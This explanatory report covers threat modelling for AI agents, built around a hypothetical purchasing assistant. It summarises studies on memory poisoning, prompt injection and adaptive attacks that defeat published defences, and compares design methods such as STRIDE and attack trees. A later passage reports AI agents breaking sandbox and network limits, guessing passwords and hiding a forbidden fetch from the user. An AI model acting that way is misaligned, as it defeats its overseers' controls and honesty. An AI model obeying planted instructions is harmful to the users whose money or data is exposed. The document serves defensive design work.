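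With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With the six correct records, it succeeded about 6% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and never on Llama. Retrieving ten records instead of three raised the rates to 38% and 27%, because the prompt now included entries that had previously ranked too low.

The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. The GPT-4o-mini agent seldom retrieved the poisoned records. With Llama, the researchers think the correct examples outweighed the poisoned ones.

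Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from one pair of patients and one test question. Dong and colleagues had also included legitimate queries in their tests, usually 50, but none concerned the victim. The two correct records about the victim in Sunil and colleagues' test may therefore have mattered more than the total of six.

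The effect of extra legitimate records seems to depend on the data. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of legitimate queries from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it hardly changed for the shopping agent. They suggest that the queries in the first set are short and similar across patients, so the agent often retrieves a legitimate record instead of a poisoned one.

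A better-designed attack can get a poisoned memory retrieved even when it competes with many legitimate ones. Wang and colleagues increased the number of legitimate memories from 1,000 to 7,000 and planted a single poisoned one. For questions containing the trigger phrase, the poisoned memory still came first in the search results more than 95% of the time. A large memory offers some protection against crude attacks, but a designer should not rely on it against an attacker who has optimised the text for retrieval.

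Some agents do not search their memory. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 attack tests to compare two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always present. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. HERMES also has a looser rule about what to save and compacts its memory sooner.

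| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction stored | 34% | 67% |
| Later behaviour affected, if stored | 17% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both systems used the same model, so the difference comes from how they write and read memory. The way HERMES handles memory also helps it with long tasks, so a designer who copies OpenClaw's more cautious design may lose some usefulness. Other models could produce different rates, and in some tests the researchers put the malicious text directly into the prompt, labelled as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it.

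### Whether the agent acts on it

An agent can store a malicious rule without obeying it. In Leong's tests, 7 of the 29 model versions sent email to the attacker's address in at least nine runs out of ten, and another 11 did so in some runs. GPT-5.4 stored the forwarding rule in all 40 runs but never sent the attacker anything.

GPT-5.4's score of zero doesn't show that it resisted the attack, because the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news to put in it. When Leong supplied the content in a follow-up and asked for the email to be sent, GPT-5.4 sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also scored zero, did so in 5 and 6 of 20 runs. A low rate at this stage may mean only that the agent had no reason to use the note during the test. In the purchasing assistant, a false account number could go unused for months until an invoice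 arrived.

Leong also found two ways to get a falsely reassuring result. In an early trial with 21 models, the collection held no malicious document, so the attack could not reach the agent and succeeded in none of 210 runs. Later, a software bug discarded the text that agents tried to save. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. The October 2026 figures given here come from the corrected software, but those runs still did not test retrieval, because the collection held only three documents and most searches returned all of them.

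The format of an agent's memories also affects this stage. Torres and colleagues report an average activation rate of about 60%. ExpeL had the lowest rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. It stores examples of how it completed past tasks, which the researchers think an agent is less likely to treat as facts. This did not protect it against every attack, since ExpeL followed the AgentDojo injection 92% of the time, far more often than the other designs.

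The wording of the planted text mattered too. Polite statements of fact were much less effective than orders at getting agents to exceed their limits, for example by sending email without the review the user required. Orders were least effective at getting agents to leak sensitive information, but polite statements worked about as well for that as for the attacker's other aims.

### Cases in products and use by real attackers

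Dash and colleagues say real-world incidents have illustrated the risk in three products. They cite a 2025 report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Google's Gemini, a 2025 report by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 on Amazon Bedrock, and a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender research team on Microsoft Azure. Their list does not show whether each incident involved a researcher planting a memory in a test account or somebody targeting real users. It is good evidence that memory poisoning is possible outside purpose-built test agents, but it does not show how often criminals use it.

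The experiments do not settle that question either, because researchers ran all of them on test systems, often with simulated tools. Attackers have manipulated agents in other ways. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 news report that hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting access, but they do not suggest that the hackers planted anything in the chatbot's memory.

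The formula therefore gives the chance of harm per attempt, but the number of attempts is unknown. For a finance team, that number may not be small, because criminals already research companies and send their staff convincing false emails, a fraud known as business email compromise. Such an email could poison an assistant's memory even if the attacker doesn't know the assistant exists.

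## The argument for dealing with these threats at the design stage

A team could build an agent first and add protections once it works. The argument for settling the main protections beforehand has four premises:

1. Current language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Training and filtering make attacks succeed less often, but they give no guarantee against an attacker who adapts and retries.
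3. The harm an attack can do depends on what the surrounding system lets the model do.
4. Limits on the model's actions cost less to set before the team builds the agent than afterwards.

The conclusion is that the team should set those limits at the design stage. The first three premises are reasons to put limits outside the model, but only the fourth is about when to do it. The published evidence for the fourth premise is weaker than its popularity suggests.

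### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

The first premise rests on David C's argument, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query, which keeps commands and data apart. Researchers are trying to detect injected text, train models to prioritise real instructions, and mark data more clearly. David C thinks these methods can make attacks harder, but he describes them all as attempts to overlay this distinction on a technology that does not make it.

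He also cites the history of SQL injection as a warning. Security researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected against injection. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

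The comparison may be too hopeful. Owners of badly built websites could eventually adopt a complete fix. If nobody finds one for prompt injection, the owner of an agent with too much access will have to remove some of that access, which may mean redesigning the work that depends on it.

### What training and filtering achieve

The best evidence for the second premise is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. Three changed the wording of the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four used a separate detector, and two relied on a secret that the attacker supposedly did not know. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90%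 of the time against most of the 12.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The lowest success rates for adapted attacks were 71% against PIGuard, a detector, and 76% against MELON, which relies on a secret. The rate against MELON rose to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

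Two of the 12 defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. An ordinary fraudster would probably do worse. The researchers still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what a finance team receives.

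Newer models resist attacks much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model in July 2026, includes three tests in which an attacker refined its attacks over many attempts. These are the results with extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% | 13 | 4 |
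| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
| Web browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |

The safeguards include probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browsing test, a classifier also blocked tool calls that looked dangerous.

Anthropic argues that these conditions favour the attacker, who could practise on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the target system and risks detection with every attempt. That is fair, but in the coding test the attacker had practised on earlier models and then used the results against Opus 5. In CAISI's hijacking evaluation, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% once the team developed attacks for the model being tested, which is a reason not to treat 0.56% as a ceiling.

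The card also reports results on a benchmark of ready-made attacks. The attacks came from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan and described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, according to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. For the benchmark, the organisers added 28 new scenarios and kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

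OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is very different. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the model failed on only 0.05% of direct injections by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so the model was tested against an attacker it had been trained to resist, and the test did not include text hidden in documents. A designer comparing models needs results from the same test, preferably one that resembles the planned agent's use. Attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test and 29.7% in the browsing test, both without safeguards.

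Gray Swan has since started a tracker that includes newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that rates of compromise within 15 attacks range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Current models therefore vary widely in how well they resist attacks.

### What retrying does to a low success rate

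If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A rate of 1% is realistic for a protected agent. Anthropic measured 1.4% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working in a browser with improved safeguards.

Real attempts, like those in CAISI's evaluation, are not independent. Published results for repeated attempts show how much difference this makes. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from the technology news site VentureBeat.

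| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the worked example only by coincidence. The formula overstates the risk, increasingly so as the number of attempts grows, but repeated attempts still turn a seemingly negligible rate into a substantial one. Opus 5's rate rises from 0.56% to about one coding scenario in three.

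An attacker can also try different approaches within one conversation. Cisco tested 15 models with direct attacks of this kind, and SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% over several turns. Against three Amazon models, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single messages, so the effect is common but not universal.

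An attacker can send the purchasing assistant another email with almost no effort, and can send the same email to a hundred companies. The team still has some influence over the number of attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine their attacks, and the failures may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### How the surrounding system limits the harm

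To test the third premise, David C imagines giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The worst the attacker could do with them is the worst that prompt injection could do through the agent. He therefore wants designers to focus on safeguards in ordinary program code that restrict what the system can do, as well as trying to keep malicious text out.

Some simple arithmetic shows why. If *n* attacks reach an agent in a year, each succeeds with probability *p*, and no success can cost more than *L*, then

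expected yearly loss ≤ *n* × *p* × *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 malicious emails reach the purchasing assistant, a proportion *p* = 0.2% of them succeed, and each success costs at most *L* = 5,000 pounds. The expected loss is then at most 10,000 pounds. An attacker who finds better wording might raise *p* to 20%, and the bound to a million pounds, but could not raise *L* through wording if ordinary code enforces it.

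The purchasing assistant doesn't yet have such a limit. Its 5,000-pound cap only applies to each invoice separately, so one successful attack could lead to ten payments of 4,900 pounds. A limit on the daily total would restrict how much an attacker could take in a day.

OpenAI found a similar problem when it used GPT-Red to attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red got the machine to cut the price of a stocked item to the 50-cent floor, then to list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. A price floor limits the loss on a cheap snack, but it does little to limit the loss on an expensive product and doesn't protect other customers' orders.

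The third premise holds only if the agent cannot get around the limits and they cover every route to harm, including easily missed ones such as the image display used in EchoLeak or false advice that leads a person to make a payment.

### Whether late fixes really cost more

Writers on software security often support the fourth premise with a ratio. Synopsys, a company that has sold security testing tools, wrote that the cost of fixing an issue "increases exponentially" as software moves through development, and cited the Systems Sciences Institute at IBM. In a popular version of the claim, a fix costs 100 times as much once the software is in use.

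Laurent Bossavit, a software developer, tried to find the original study behind the IBM figures. According to Slashdot's summary of his findings, many publications cite a textbook by Roger Pressman for the figures, which makes them look firmer than they are. Bossavit concluded that the institute was a training programme for IBM employees. He adds in his notes, *Rubric*, that the project data, if any exist, date from 1981 at the latest and perhaps from 1967. The claim had reached security writing by 2007, when a book on security metrics cited the source as a "monograph".

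Other old sources do report that errors cost more to fix later. IfSQ's *Catching defects during testing is 10 times more expensive* lists several for the finding that construction errors cost 10 to 25 times more to fix after release, starting with a 1976 article by Michael Fagan in the *IBM Systems Journal*. But *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016), the largest study of the question when it appeared, found that resolving issues in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than resolving them soon after they arose. It examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014.

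The claim is poorly supported as a general law, and a business case for secure design should not include a 100-fold saving. However, none of this evidence is about AI agents, and Menzies and colleagues measured repair effort, which excludes any damage done before the repair.

Particular decisions make a better case for the fourth premise. Lowering the purchasing assistant's payment limit is a small change at any time, but adding provenance labels, which record where each piece of data came from, is harder once the assistant has saved notes without them. After a year, the team may have no way to find out which notes began as a supplier's email, and would have to check every note or delete them all. Dividing the shared store among the team's twelve members would raise the same difficulty, because somebody would have to decide who should keep each old note.

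Even where a late change is easy, the agent runs without the protection until someone makes it. Lowering a payment limit in the second week doesn't recover money sent in the first. The fourth premise is therefore true of some limits and doubtful for others, but delay creates a risk for all of them. That is enough to support the conclusion, especially for memory and for actions that nobody can undo.

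### Objections

Models are becoming more robust, so a designer might reasonably expect the problem to shrink without elaborate limits. In a competition in spring 2025, a single query made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The tests have changed since then, but models have also improved on the same test. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding and from 31.5% to 3.70% in browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with safeguards on, browsing attacks failed in all 129 scenarios.

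The result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios applies to the whole product. Part of the protection came from the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and without the safeguards attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The objection still has some force, because as models improve, a team can sensibly relax limits on actions that are easy to reverse, such as drafting a reply. But a large payment needs a firm limit even at a very low success rate, because *L* is so high.

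Restrictions also make agents less useful. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the purchasing assistant from paying any invoice it had just read in a supplier's email, and paying those invoices is much of the reason for having it. Better training can avoid this loss of usefulness. OpenAI found no loss of capability and no increase in needless refusals after training against GPT-Red.

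Restrictions can make an agent less useful, which is a reason to choose them carefully. The design stage is a good time to do this because the team can still divide the work differently. For example, one component could read invoices and another could pay only those that match an order and a verified account. If no arrangement is both useful and safe enough, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model, which is easier to accept before anyone depends on the agent.

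A threat model that lists only outside attackers also misses agents that overstep without any prompting from an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's card describes smaller cases from its internal use of Opus 5. A near-final version fetched a website with a command-line program, although its instructions prohibited this, and did not tell the user. An earlier version tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox, using a method similar to one that another model had exploited in training, but failed because this sandbox did not have the weakness. Anthropic found attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

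The written rule failed and the enforced limit held, which supports the third premise whether or not there is an attacker. But the limits have to cover every path. In another case, an earlier version lost its login to a service, guessed common passwords, and finally got in by a path that somebody had left open. The threat model should therefore list the agent itself as a possible source of harm and describe what would happen if the agent misused each tool for reasons of its own.

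### When to reopen the threat model

An agent's boundary can change in an afternoon. Suppose the finance team gives the purchasing assistant a web search tool for checking suppliers. Strangers' web pages now enter the context window, and the search queries can carry confidential prices out. A threat model from the design stage would include neither route. This objection is correct about any threat model that a team writes once and files away, so the team should also decide at the design stage which changes will reopen it:

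- The agent gains a tool, or an existing tool gains an operation or a higher limit.
- The agent starts reading a new source, or new people become able to write to an old one, for example when suppliers can add comments to order records.
- The team changes what the agent saves, how long it keeps it, how it summarises long sessions, or who shares the store.
- The team changes the model, its settings or its safeguards.
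- An approval step disappears, or requests become so frequent that people approve them without reading.
- The agent gets new users, a new purpose, or a connection to another agent.
- An incident, a near miss or a newly published attack contradicts something the threat model assumed.

A change of model belongs on the list even when it is an upgrade. Opus 5 was slightly less resistant than Sonnet 5 in the coding test, although Anthropic released it later. Settings matter too, and their effects are hard to predict. Switching off extended reasoning raised the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in browsing.

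Some of these changes are not the team's decision. A tool's provider may add a function, or the model's developer may withdraw an old version. One named person should therefore watch for such changes, and the team should set a review date in case that person misses one.

A review can usually cover only what has changed. For a new tool, the team can apply David C's test and ask what an attacker with direct access to the tool could do, first with that tool alone and then with the agent's existing tools as well. The team can reword the greeting in the assistant's draft replies without a review, but a change to its rule about which facts to save needs one, because Dash and colleagues found that vague rules of that kind help attackers get false entries into memory.

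## Threat modelling methods and how they apply to agents

A team that may have to revise its threat model several times a year needs a repeatable way to produce one. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. The older methods predate language-model agents, and several authors have since extended them.

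### The four questions

Threat modelling works through four questions:

1. "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, often with a diagram.
2. "What can go wrong?" It lists the threats.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" It decides how to handle each threat.
4. "Did we do a good job?" It reviews the analysis and what came of it.

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2024) describes refining the framework's wording between 2006 and 2014. He prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to re-analyse everything it has already built. That advice needs some care with agents, because a new tool is rarely self-contained when its results enter the same context window as everything else.

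He keeps the second question open-ended so that people without security training can answer it. For example, the person on the finance team who knows most about fake invoices may never have heard of prompt injection.

The third question has four kinds of answer. If the danger is a false account number in the purchasing assistant's notes, the team could mitigate it by having a person check every changed number, eliminate it by never letting the assistant store account numbers, transfer it through insurance, or accept it for small sums. Shostack counts a decision not to act, with the reason for it, as a useful result.

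*Question 4*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, suggests answering the fourth question by identifying which design decisions the analysis influenced, or by having someone assess the system's security. A threat model that did not change the design was probably unnecessary or done too late.

### Data-flow diagrams

Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. It shows external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes that handle data, and data stores. Arrows show how data moves between them, and dashed lines mark trust boundaries.

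For the false account number, the diagram would show a supplier sending an email across a trust boundary into the mailbox. The assistant, a process, reads the email and writes to the shared notes, a data store. Later it reads the notes and sends a request to the payment tool, which instructs the bank.

This notation suits programs that treat their input only as data. In an agent, any arrow into the model may also carry something the model treats as a command. It helps to label each such arrow with who could have written the text, rather than which component delivered it. The arrow from the notes to the model would then be labelled "suppliers, through the assistant" instead of "the team's own notes".

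The diagram also doesn't show when things happen, such as the assistant writing the note on Monday and another person's session using it on Thursday. A sequence diagram shows this better because it lists messages in order. Shostack treats data-flow diagrams as optional, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends making several representations because no single view is ideal.

### STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE, a set of six threat categories for answering the second question. A team usually goes through the diagram part by part and considers whether each category applies.

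| Category | What goes wrong | Example in the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or system | An attacker's email appears to come from a known supplier |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without authority | A false account number enters the notes |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because the records do not prove it | The log shows that the assistant wrote the note, but not which email prompted it |
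| Information disclosure | Someone learns what they should not | A draft reply to one supplier contains another's prices |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | A flood of long emails exhausts the budget for model queries |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone does what they have no permission to do | A supplier who may only send email causes a payment |

*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) classifies attacks on an agent's reasoning and goals as tampering, memory poisoning as both tampering and information disclosure, and unauthorised actions as elevation of privilege. Information disclosure is an odd fit for the false account number, which reveals nothing.

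Tampering fits better, though not perfectly. In ordinary tampering, the attacker changes data without permission. Here the supplier is allowed to send email and the assistant is allowed to write notes, so no access check fails. A reviewer will recognise the tampering only by checking who composed the content, rather than which account saved it.

One attack can also fall under several categories as it proceeds. The email involves spoofing if the sender is an impostor, the note is tampering, and the payment is elevation of privilege, because an outsider has used the assistant's authority, just as the user in Hardy's example used the compiler's.

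### When every component passes

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Christian Schneider, 2026) describes a hypothetical STRIDE review of an email assistant like the one in the EchoLeak attack. The mailbox has authentication, a filter screens the retrieved text, only authorised people can change the system prompt, and the tools are on an approved list with permission checks. Every component passes the review, but one email can still make the assistant leak data.

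The purchasing assistant could pass in the same way. Every permission check would work as designed while the assistant paid 4,800 pounds into an attacker's account.

Schneider attributes the failure to three features of such attacks: the attacker's meaning survives from one step to the next, the harm comes from the connection between steps, and each step uses a legitimate function. He says STRIDE would expose the problem if applied to the whole attack path. His imagined reviewer is also rather lenient, and passes the retrieval component partly because the system does not directly trust retrieved content. EchoLeak disproved that assumption, and a stricter reviewer might have caught the problem without a new method.

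Shostack warns that security specialists who fear missing threats that arise from combinations of parts tend to study ever larger systems, and that the team can act on a smaller share of what they find. This matters most where many teams own the parts, but the purchasing assistant has a single loop and five parts, so tracing a few complete paths through it takes little extra work.

### Following an attack through five zones

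Schneider traces paths with the help of five zones:

- input surfaces, which include emails, documents and the descriptions of tools
- planning and reasoning
- tool execution
- memory and state
- communication between agents

The team assigns each component to a zone and lists every entry point an attacker could use. For each entry point, it devises a concrete attack and follows it from zone to zone, noting at every step what could stop it and what would happen if that defence failed. The false account number starts in the input zone, passes through planning and tool execution into memory, and then returns to planning and tool execution in a later session. Reviewers who treat storage as the end of the path can easily miss this return.

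*Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's slide deck on the same method, calls every hand-off between zones a trust boundary and lists review questions for each. One question for the boundary between tools and memory is whether unvalidated tool output can reach persistent memory. The slides treat any answer other than "yes" as a gap, but "yes" is the bad answer to this question, so the checklist needs rewording before use.

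### Attack trees

Schneider turns the most serious paths into attack trees. The root is the attacker's goal, and the branches are the conditions for reaching it. The attacker needs every branch under an AND node but only one under an OR node. Schneider writes each goal as a short story with a persona, an aim and an impact, to avoid vague roots such as "attacker compromises the agent". For example, a fraudster posing as a supplier wants the assistant to remember a new account number so that the next invoice payment goes to the fraudster.

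A small tree for that story looks like this:

- Goal: the assistant pays the fraudster's account (AND)
  - The false number enters the notes (OR)
    - The email tells the assistant to save it
    - The assistant decides by itself that it is worth saving
    - The number survives into a session summary
  - A later session retrieves the note
  - The payment tool accepts an account number taken from a note

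If the branches under an OR node are independent and branch *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, then

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

while the probability of an AND node is the product of its branches, as in the three-stage formula for memory poisoning. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three ways into the notes works 20% of the time. The chance that the number gets in is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. A filter that stops every explicit instruction to save something closes one branch and lowers this only to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If the payment tool refuses account numbers from notes, one factor of the AND node becomes zero. The tree thus shows where a control is worth most, even when the figures are guesses.

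Schneider's slides illustrate the idea with a classifier that blocks about 85% of injections and a second safeguard that stops about 70%. Multiplying the failure rates gives 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%, but this estimate holds only if the two fail independently and the attacker doesn't adapt. Nasr and colleagues' results show that the second assumption is unsafe, so a tree is better for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

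After attaching controls to the tree, the team assumes that each one fails, or that the attacker knows about it. Schneider wants at least two independent controls on every high-priority node. He also checks each type of session for Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. This check is aimed at data theft, so a session could pass it and still make the false payment, which needs no private data.

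### MAESTRO and its seven layers

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), published by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, Ken Huang argues that STRIDE lacks categories for attacks on machine learning and for the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents. His method, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each.

| Layer | Examples of listed threats |
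|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Inputs crafted to fool the model, hidden backdoors |
| 2. Data operations | Tampering with stored data, compromised retrieval pipelines |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Malicious code in libraries, weak input validation |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Compromised software containers, hijacked computing resources |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | False monitoring data, leaks through logs |
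| 6. Security and compliance | Attacks on AI agents that do security work |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Goal manipulation, tool misuse, impersonation of agents |

The team breaks its system into these layers and finds threats within each layer, then between layers. It rates the threats by likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, then implements and monitors them. MAESTRO therefore allows for attacks that chain across layers. In Huang's example, an attacker enters through the infrastructure and puts malicious data into the agent's store, which corrupts the model's next update.

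Its main benefit is coverage, since a team focused on emails and payments might otherwise never consider its monitoring tools or the libraries in its harness. But the lists do not name memory poisoning. In them, "data poisoning" means corrupting training data, so a team has to recognise the false note as a case of data tampering in layer 2. The note's consequence appears in layer 7, as goal manipulation or tool misuse. Schneider uses the layers as a final check for blind spots, which suits them well.

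### ATFAA and ASTRIDE

Narajala and Narayan propose ATFAA, the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents. It groups nine threats into five domains: the agent's reasoning, persistence over time, execution of actions, trust between identities, and evasion of oversight. Each threat has a STRIDE category and ratings for likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection.

The detection rating is a useful addition. Memory poisoning gets the worst possible score on it because the harm may appear months after the attacker's text arrived. The framework also describes a feedback loop in which an agent acts on a false belief, logs the result, and later retrieves its own log as evidence that the belief was true. A single pass through a diagram would miss this loop.

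ATFAA is less helpful for choosing defences. Against memory poisoning, it mainly recommends integrity verification, such as cryptographic checks on stored data. These checks detect changes made to a note after the assistant saved it, but the false account number would pass because it was already false when the assistant saved it.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning. A separate category makes these threats harder to overlook, but it groups causes with results.

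Their larger aim is to automate threat modelling. Three models that can interpret images each propose threats from an architecture diagram, and a fourth reconciles the proposals into one threat model. This could give a small team a quick first draft. But the models analyse only the diagram, so they would miss a channel like EchoLeak's image display if the diagram left it out.

### Starting from the harmful action

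System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) works in the opposite direction, starting with the losses the team cannot accept. The team then diagrams who or what controls each process, which commands they give and what feedback they rely on, and looks for commands that could lead to a loss. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the original method, STPA, to prevent accidents, and William Young worked with her to extend it to security.

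A command can be unsafe in four ways, which for the payment tool would be:

- The command is missing when needed: the assistant fails to pay an invoice that is due.
- The command causes harm: the assistant pays an account that the team never verified.
- The timing or order is wrong: the assistant pays before the goods arrive.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long: a recurring payment, if the tool offered one, continues after the contract ends.

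The team then works out why the controller might issue such a command. A controller acts on the information it has, and the assistant gets a supplier's bank details partly from its notes. A wrong note can therefore cause an unsafe payment, whether a fraudster planted it, the supplier changed banks, or the model misread an invoice. The other methods start mostly from attackers and would tend to miss the last two causes. STPA-Sec gives less help in working out how a fraudster gets text into the notes, so the team still needs a list of attack techniques.

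### From an email to a payment

Any of these methods can help a team find the false account number, but they start from different points and tend to miss different threats.

| Method | Where the team starts | What it finds on this path | What it may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE by component | Each part of the diagram | The forged sender and the altered notes | That permitted steps combine into a theft |
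| Five zones and attack trees | Each source of text | The whole chain, including the return from memory | Wrong notes that involve no attacker |
| MAESTRO | Each layer | Tampered data and tool misuse | The note itself, if the team follows the lists literally |
| ATFAA | Nine known threats | The delay between the note and the payment | How this particular assistant decides what to save |
| ASTRIDE | An architecture diagram | Context poisoning and an unsafe tool call | Anything missing from the diagram |
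| STPA-Sec | An unacceptable payment | Attacks, outdated notes and model errors alike | Attacks that lead to a loss nobody listed |

For an agent with one or two dangerous actions, working backwards from those actions probably takes the least effort, because there are far fewer harmful payments to consider than possible emails. Tracing forward from each outside source then shows how an attacker could cause those actions. STRIDE is still useful for finding ordinary flaws in the components, such as a mailbox with a weak password. An agent that can run arbitrary code has too many possible harmful actions to list, so forward tracing matters more for it.

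### Methods and threat libraries

A method is a procedure for examining a system, whereas a threat library lists what has gone wrong or could go wrong in other systems. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications and its earlier guide are libraries. They supply common names for threats, but ticking off ten names does not show a team whether a supplier's email can reach its payment tool. Schneider compares using the list without the zones to having a checklist with no map. By this definition, ATFAA is mostly a library, although it is called a framework, while MAESTRO combines a procedure with lists.

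MITRE ATLAS is a library of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Narajala and Narayan judged in 2025 that it focused heavily on attacks on machine-learning models and did not adequately cover agents. MITRE revises the library, so that judgement may be out of date. A team that cites ATLAS for context or memory poisoning should take the entry's name and identifier from the current version and record the version number.

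Libraries also help a team connect its findings to an audit. In May 2026, OWASP published a table that links its ten agent risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. OWASP cautions that the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". The requirements listed for memory poisoning cover measures such as input filtering and logging, but Schneider found none specifically for labelling the source of retrieved text. He therefore treats the attack tree as the main record and derives the audit evidence from it. A team that worked only from the standard could pass an audit without provenance labels.

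### Evidence that the methods work

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network. They identified ten threats and scored each with

*R* = *P* × *I* × *E*

where *P* is likelihood, *I* is impact and *E* is how easy the threat is to exploit, each from 1 to 3. Overloading the agent scored the maximum of 27. Manipulation of memory and context scored 12, and goal manipulation and knowledge-base poisoning scored 9 each.

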